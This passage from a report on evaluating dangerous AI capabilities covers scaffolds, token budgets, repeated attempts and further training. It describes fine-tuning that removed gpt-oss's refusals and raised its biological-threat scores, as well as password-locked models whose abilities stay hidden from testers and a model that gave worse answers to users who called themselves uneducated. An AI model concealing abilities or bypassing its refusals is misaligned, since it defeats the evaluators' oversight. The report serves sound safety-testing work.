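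An average can also hide large changes on individual tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score, and recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds. This is especially important for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need only one method that works. Testers should look at the best result for each dangerous task as well as the average, then repeat those successes to check that they weren't luck.

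The best scaffold also varies by model. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests scientific work, moving four models from Codex to Claude Code helped some and hurt others. This may be partly because developers train models for particular scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a finding that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while base models varied far less.

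### When someone else has the better setup

In late 2025 Poetiq, a small AI company, beat Google's own best system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark by building a scaffold around a cheaper Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. Each puzzle in the benchmark shows a few examples of a hidden rule applied to coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own, at $0.81 per puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, verified that the same model reached 54% in Poetiq's scaffold, at $31 per puzzle. Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

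Poetiq's scaffold uses a refinement loop, in which the system proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries to improve it. ARC puzzles suit this method because the solver can test any candidate rule on the puzzle's examples. Performance would be much harder to improve this way on tasks that give no such feedback. Chollet and colleagues note that each scaffold of this kind they have seen works only in a particular domain.

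Poetiq spent about 38 times as much per puzzle as plain Gemini 3 Pro, so comparing the two probably overstates how much the design itself helped. The comparison with Deep Think is better evidence for the design, because Poetiq scored nine points higher at about 40% of the cost.

Poetiq also reused the scaffold with other models. It reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5 and later 75% with GPT-5.2, without any changes made for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. But models soon beat the original result without the scaffold. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The scaffold had given its users early access to performance that later models reached unaided. If a scaffold did the same for a dangerous capability, a developer could lose a few months it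 was counting on to prepare safeguards.

Independent evaluators can also miss what a developer knows about its own model. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its staff read the runs and found that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long enough. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

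ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison with a stronger model on games that are not public. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The better result also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. With reasoning effort set to low, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

ARC Prize had deliberately used a minimal scaffold to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It now reports both results. Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products for finding out what the best models can do. Dangerous capability evaluations are meant to find out what models can do, so the score from the better setup should count.

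Some large gains deserve less trust than others. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, but it tested the system on the public games. These are easier, and a program that replays recorded human moves can also score 100% on them, as *ARC-AGI-3* notes.

### Do better models need scaffolds less?

Several results suggest that the choice of scaffold matters more for weaker models. Epoch AI says the effect on them is especially large, and the biggest differences in *InfoOrgBench* were for two small models. In Starace's experiment with general-assistant tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier tasks was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, after excluding runs spoiled by a software fault.

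On Starace's harder tasks that pattern disappeared. Haiku's gap was 26 points and Sonnet's was 22, close to Opus's 28. One possible reason is how the agents dealt with errors. When a tool failed partway through a hard task, agents in the simplest scaffold still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% in the two scaffolds that separated planning from action. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have affected the results, since the models could otherwise have done more of the planning themselves. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder tasks was only 6 points, so not every strong model has a gap as large as the Claude models'.

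Results on CORE-Bench are further evidence that better models can depend more on the right scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold, while Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code. Alternatively, detailed instructions that helped weaker models may have hindered stronger ones.

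A scaffold that makes up for a weakness, such as poor planning, loses much of its value when a new model no longer has that weakness. But even the best models still need scaffolds to remember what they have done and see the results of their actions, and a stronger model can make more use of that information on a long task. For most current models, the choice between good general-purpose scaffolds probably changes the score by only a few points, but an unsuitable scaffold can still hide half of what the model can do.

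### Signs of poor elicitation

A reviewer can often spot a weak test without running the model. The following signs draw mainly on the guidance from METR and NAAIMES:

- The report gives a score but not the model version, scaffold, tools, reasoning setting, hosting company or number of attempts.
- The agent fails many easy tasks. Success should approach 100% as tasks get easier, so failures at the bottom usually point to a problem with the setup.
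- Many runs fail in the same simple way, for example through refusals, badly formatted answers or giving up with most of the token budget left.
- Nobody has explained why the failed runs failed, or the report calls them limits of the model without describing any attempt to fix them.
- The testers tried only one scaffold, or used one built for older models and never compared it with the developer's own product.
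- Repeated runs of one task give wildly different results. METR's example is a series of scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which could mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the agent sometimes crashes.
- The score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the testers fitted the setup too closely to the practice tasks.
- The total fell after the testers excluded or repeated some runs. METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

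A reviewer should also ask who supplied the evidence behind the declarations. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how it trained the model and how well it elicited the model's abilities. An outside evaluator may have no other way to get this information, but readers should know which claims it took on trust.

The best check is to let another team try to beat the score, as METR recommends. This happened with CORE-Bench, though nobody had planned it. The week after the benchmark team published its 42% for Opus 4.5, Carlini told them that a different scaffold did far better, and they confirmed his result within three days.

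## Choosing how much computation the model may spend

Testers have to stop the agent at some point, however good the scaffold, usually with a token budget. Until recently, the exact size of that budget rarely mattered. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) explains that older models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Frontier models released since November 2025 have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber evaluations usually allow.

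A score at a single compute budget is one point on a capability curve, which plots performance against test-time compute. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do in that setup.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Extra compute can go into one long attempt (serial use) or into several separate ones (parallel use). In a long attempt, the agent can test an idea, notice a mistake and try something else. With separate attempts, the agent starts from scratch each time, and one attempt may avoid an error that ruined the others.

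Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A tester who ran the task only five times would have a 90% chance of seeing no success.

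The formula applies to the success rate on a single task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. A model that averages 2% on 100 tasks might solve two of them every time and never solve the rest, so 100 attempts at each task would still leave it at 2%. Real results fall between this case and one where the model has the same success rate on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. But METR runs each task only six times, and a model with a 2% chance of solving a task would fail all six runs 89% of the time. GPT-5 may therefore be able to solve some of the tasks it never solved if it is given 100 attempts at each.

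A success also has to be recognisable. An attacker who tries 100 ways into a server finds out which one worked. But someone with 100 protocols for making a pathogen, two of them correct, can't tell which to use without testing them in a laboratory, and picking one at random gives only a 2% chance of success. In a 2024 experiment by Brown and colleagues, cited in METR (2026), a review of ways to measure capability, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of samples increased ten-thousandfold. But where no automatic check existed, common ways of picking an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

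In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Yang and colleagues tested how well models choose among their own answers. Five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, then chose one to submit. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376, fewer than when each model answered once. Often the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Submitting whichever program passed the most of the task's public examples, regardless of the model's choice, raised it to 453.

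Maths problems don't come with such examples. In parallel attempts at 60 problems, the model Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 but submitted a correct answer to only 30. With a single attempt, it got 31 right. So if parallel attempts seem to make a model worse, testers should check how the system chooses between them before attributing the drop to the model.

Automatic checks can also accept wrong answers, and more attempts make it more likely that at least one will pass. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that only ever gives wrong answers has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100).

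Some tasks don't allow a fresh start. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then block the next attempt. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes of METR said that taking the best of several attempts might count as cheating, because most real tasks are hard to reset and have no clear measure of success. Testers should count one success in k attempts as evidence of a dangerous capability only if the actor could recognise the success and withstand the failures.

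### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The fullest evidence on larger budgets comes from a June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues. They tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks covering software, maths, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks. In the first, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a system to obtain hidden text, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

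All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. Agents saw whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a separate model ended the attempt if it classified three or more answers in a row as equivalent. To keep long attempts going, the researchers used compaction, which summarised an agent's older work once its record passed 130,000 tokens.

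The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the typical published level, or the top of the typical range, to the largest tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budget increases differ widely.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 very hard maths problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
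| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The researchers raised the budget on TerminalBench by only about a third, so the gain there looks negligible. If scores keep rising at the same rate for each proportional increase in budget, a tenfold increase would bring the second-largest gain in the table. Models also differ widely around the averages, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam.

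The measured gain depends on the starting token budget as much as the final one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows much smaller gains because its starting budgets already capture most of that improvement.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget. By that rule, all six models on TerminalBench, all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of the five on The Last Ones were still improving at that budget. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between the typical budget and the largest one. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens.

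Submitting more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the later answers added 25.2 points if the agent learned that it was wrong and 9.3 if it didn't. An attacker running exploits against a copy of the target gets this kind of feedback, but someone asking an expert question that nobody nearby can answer does not.

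Some of these scores are generous even without feedback, because the researchers credited an attempt if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten attempts sharing the same total budget. Ten attempts raised the share of solved tasks from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Hard maths and software tasks need long stretches of connected work, so dividing the budget leaves each attempt with too few tokens. On FrontierMath, ten attempts solved more tasks than one only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam.

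Splitting helped most on HealthBench, where the result rose from 50% to 78%, but this gain is probably overstated. For about a third of the answers checked, the grading model's score differed from those of two stronger graders by more than 0.2, on a scale where 0.38 was the pass mark. Each of the ten attempts is another chance for a grading error to lift a weak answer over the pass mark, which weakens McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers there.

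Newer models benefit more from large budgets mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, but only in four of six benchmarks. Testing with a small budget can therefore miss much of the difference between old and new models.

### How the budget moves a time horizon

AISI's cyber work shows why the token budget matters for thresholds. Agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Further progress on hard tasks therefore soon requires very large budgets, but a tester who stops at 10 million tokens misses the tasks that agents can solve with more.

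*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer attacks. It tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and requires no technical skill from the person running the agent. The paper reported no plateau, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off in McFadyen and colleagues' later data.

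Better models increased the number of steps completed more than the larger budget did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both ranges.

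Longer tasks need more tokens. For 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

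The computation budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its predicted success rate falls to a set level, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the budget is too small for the agent to finish long tasks, the curve drops earlier and the estimated horizon is shorter. AISI estimates that at the frontier, the 80% horizon for cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

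Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 8-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. When tested with 2.5 million tokens, a frontier model achieves that success rate on 2-hour tasks. Even a safety margin that allowed for a threefold improvement would leave it below the threshold. AISI has estimated that the length of task models can complete at this budget doubled every 4.7 months, so the developer might expect to have more than nine months before a successor needs the safeguards. With 50 million tokens, the same model can complete 14-hour tasks, well past the threshold. If task length rises smoothly between the two budgets, it passes 8 hours at roughly 20 million tokens.

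An attacker could easily afford the difference. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A horizon that doubled every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger one.

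The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that AISI kept the 2.5 million limit partly to make models comparable over time, and partly because models succeeded so often without it that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The later estimate uses a fitting method that restrains extreme results, but it still extends the curve beyond the longest task. METR similarly treats its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

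A model with a short estimated time horizon can still complete some very long attacks, because the horizon summarises tasks of all lengths. Even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Testers should look at results on individual tasks before deciding that a model is safely below an 8-hour threshold.

### When more compute does little

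In 2024, models often stopped making progress early in long runs. In the METR talk, Barnes showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet levelling off on AI research tasks while human experts kept improving over eight hours. OpenAI's o1-preview also levelled off in a single run. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when METR divided the eight hours of computing time into 30-minute attempts and kept the best result. Barnes guessed that once a model has made a mistake, the confused record of its work leads it further astray, and that a fresh start removes that record.

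Barnes expected further training to make single runs match the best of several attempts, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success. McFadyen and colleagues' results fit that prediction fairly well. On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

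Not every recent model needs a huge token budget, however. When METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, scores were still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. This matches the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro, and AISI acknowledges that its cyber findings may not hold for all software tasks. A rising curve is therefore a reason to test further, but it doesn't by itself show that a larger budget will bring a large gain.

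How much a task gains from more computation seems to depend largely on whether the agent can check its own work. When an agent runs code or tries an exploit, it can see whether the attempt worked and learn from the result. AISI suggests that gains are weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable, as in HealthBench. An agent can't easily find out whether its medical advice would have helped the patient. The same limit may apply to planning a biological attack, though the evidence so far comes from other kinds of tasks. HealthBench scores may also level off because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or because the grader can't distinguish a good answer from a better one.

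Asking a model to check its own work can make it perform worse. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress every two steps on 160 tasks that involved using apps. It completed 55, down from 78 without the reviews.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Testers who find that a new model fails a dangerous task should check whether an older model can do it, since an attacker may have access to both.

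Extra compute does not always let a cheap model replace a strong one. In Yang and colleagues' maths tests, Flash solved 52 of 60 problems when it chose among three answers, at about $0.18 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer, at $0.10 per problem. Flash costs about half as much at off-peak times, so the cost comparison depends on when it is run.

### How to set and report a budget

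The largest budget in a test should be at least as much as the relevant actor could spend. At $10 an attempt, a group with $50,000 could attempt a task 5,000 times. Even if each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the group would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts were independent and it could recognise a success.

No practical number of test runs can rule out a chance that small. Five failures in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, and 100 failures in 100 runs are compatible with a rate as high as about 3%. Testers should therefore repeat the most important tasks more often and record partial progress, which may show that an agent came close to succeeding.

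Testers can then sweep the budget, measuring performance from low to high. The cheapest way is to run every attempt at the largest budget and record how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. From those runs, testers can estimate the score at every smaller budget. METR warns that this is only an approximation, because an agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may plan differently from one that has 2.5 million. Testers should tell the agent its budget and, if a decision depends on performance at a particular budget, run a separate test at that budget.

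Testers can check for a plateau by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. Suppose an agent scores 57% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million. At that rate, a tenfold larger budget would add about 10 points, so the test has not reached the model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues' cut-off for a flat curve corresponds to a rise of 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, one extra success in the second half of the budget adds almost that much. Testers should report the uncertainty and not treat one flat stretch as proof of a plateau.

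A curve can also flatten because something other than the token budget limits the agent. A cap on steps or time may end the run before the tokens run out, and poor compaction may delete information the agent needs. Checking why failed runs ended can help testers decide what to change. Without feedback, 34% of the TerminalBench attempts used up their whole budget, compared with 6% on FrontierMath, where most ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. Raising the token budget is a sensible next step for TerminalBench, but on FrontierMath testers might get more from a new prompt or fresh attempts.

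Another way to choose a budget is to look at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A task with a 2% success rate at $10 an attempt costs $500 per success. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on its cyber study, proposes calculating this figure at several budgets. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, then falls, and eventually rises again as agents spend tokens on hopeless attempts. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but a safety test should allow a larger budget, because the hardest tasks may need more tokens and an attacker may be willing to pay extra for one success.

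METR describes the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person who can spend the same amount. On most current tasks, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The measure draws on performance across the full range of budgets, so testers don't have to pick one, but it has no finite value if the agent does better at every budget.

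A standard test can be affordable even with a large compute budget. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Very long tasks cost more, and falling prices will let both testers and attackers afford larger budgets.

A useful report gives:

- the score at several budgets, with the uncertainty and whether the curve was still rising at the end
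- the limit per attempt in tokens, and whether it counts input and reasoning tokens as well as output
- any limits on steps, time or money, and how the scaffold handled a full context window
- the number of attempts and submissions, what feedback the agent received, and how the final answer was chosen
- the average and highest cost per run, and the cost per success on the hardest tasks.

Published evaluations often omit even the token budget, the basic limit on how much computation the model may spend. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources reporting results on their benchmarks, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards, and found that 42 did not give one.

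## Training the model further, and checking that elicitation worked

Prompts, scaffolds and bigger budgets don't change the model's weights, but testers can also change them by training the model further before the test, mainly because a refusal or a bad habit can hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who wrote that way would have underrated those models.

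Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of questions, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability it is meant to reveal. An ability is hidden from testers if the model possesses it but they don't know a prompt that brings it out. Fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities without such a prompt, but it can also teach the model new ones, so a higher score after training doesn't show whether the model already had the ability.

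### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples of the task. A few good ones can be enough, but a person or another model has to be able to write them.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers instead of examples. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt at a problem with the others in its group, then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely:

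advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model succeeds in two of eight attempts, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens on exactly the problems beyond the model's current reach. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight will contain a success.

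### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used both kinds of training to test gpt-oss, but relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The details in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* help readers judge how far to trust the finding that the model stayed below "High".

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker would have more resources than a typical skilled group but fewer than a state. The researchers first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking challenges with a command line.

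Removing refusals made a big difference in biology. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. On another four tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

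The cyber training achieved much less. OpenAI attributes most of the biology gain to removing refusals and using a browser, and neither helped here. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, and the fine-tuned model didn't try the browser in 74% of cases. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

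The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs and letting the model choose among several possible next actions, but neither added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, too many to conceal easily on a live system.

Most of the remaining cyber failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. A better scaffold than the simple ones OpenAI used might partly fix these weaknesses, so the cyber result is weaker evidence of a limit than the amount of training might suggest.

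OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and the company also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models substantially more dangerous in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could already do with them and overstates how much gpt-oss added. But the researchers themselves point out that comparing each release only with existing models could let a series of small steps carry open-weight models past a threshold without any single release looking important. The margin below the High threshold in biology may also have been small, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High in that area.

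### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

OpenAI didn't expect dramatic gains in general ability, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Whether more reinforcement learning could still have helped depends partly on what such training does to a model, which is disputed.

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on maths, coding and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model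 led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

A model can also reach the correct number by luck if it tries often enough, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models found hardest. On a set of school-level maths problems, the base model solved 25 of these hard ones, and it gave at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation (supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model) raised the model's score at every number of attempts.

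Their most useful finding for a safety assessor is that the training left a lot of ability unused. All six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested produced models whose single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. So even if reinforcement learning can't add any ability, a model trained with it may still have a lot left to elicit.

Several replies dispute that condition. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This suggests that base models catch up after many attempts partly through luck, though the reasoning Yue and colleagues read by hand was mostly sound.

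Another reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports that models given prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that base models could not reach even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and the model stopped improving or got worse.

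The strongest reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that a model that could already perform two operations separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. Similar experiments had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills usually failed when a problem needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model went from almost no success to 60–70% on programming problems that combined skills in new ways, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new idea. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains only if it had already seen some two-part examples, and that it didn't improve at all without them.

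### When it does

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differed in what they could already do before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On those, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by as much as 42% on problems harder than any in pre-training. The researchers call this range the model's "edge of competence". Most of the benchmarks on which reinforcement learning seems to add nothing were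 already well covered in pre-training.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides perhaps the clearest case of training adding an ability. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, so they could check every step. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rewriting steps into a single valid step that its pre-training data did not contain.

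The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits at the easiest level, and 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the three progressively harder levels. Before this training, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that the training had never shown or required.

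These problems were hard because the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded the model's token limit. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned a shorter solution using steps it already knew, so a tester might have closed part of the gap just by raising the limit.

Agents that use tools may gain something similar, but the evidence is thin. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second based on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77, a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version fine-tuned on expert demonstrations solved 73. The reinforcement learning version solved five questions that the original had not, and failed one that the original had solved. But on maths problems that the training did not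 cover, it gained three and lost three, so a change of a few questions could easily be chance.

In one of Qu's experiments, a model needed to succeed only very rarely for reinforcement learning to build on it. Three small models could perform two operations on strings almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% on the first attempt. Gemma improved because it could already solve a few of the training problems. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts before training. A tester who looked only at the test problems could not have told the three models apart beforehand, because all of them scored zero.

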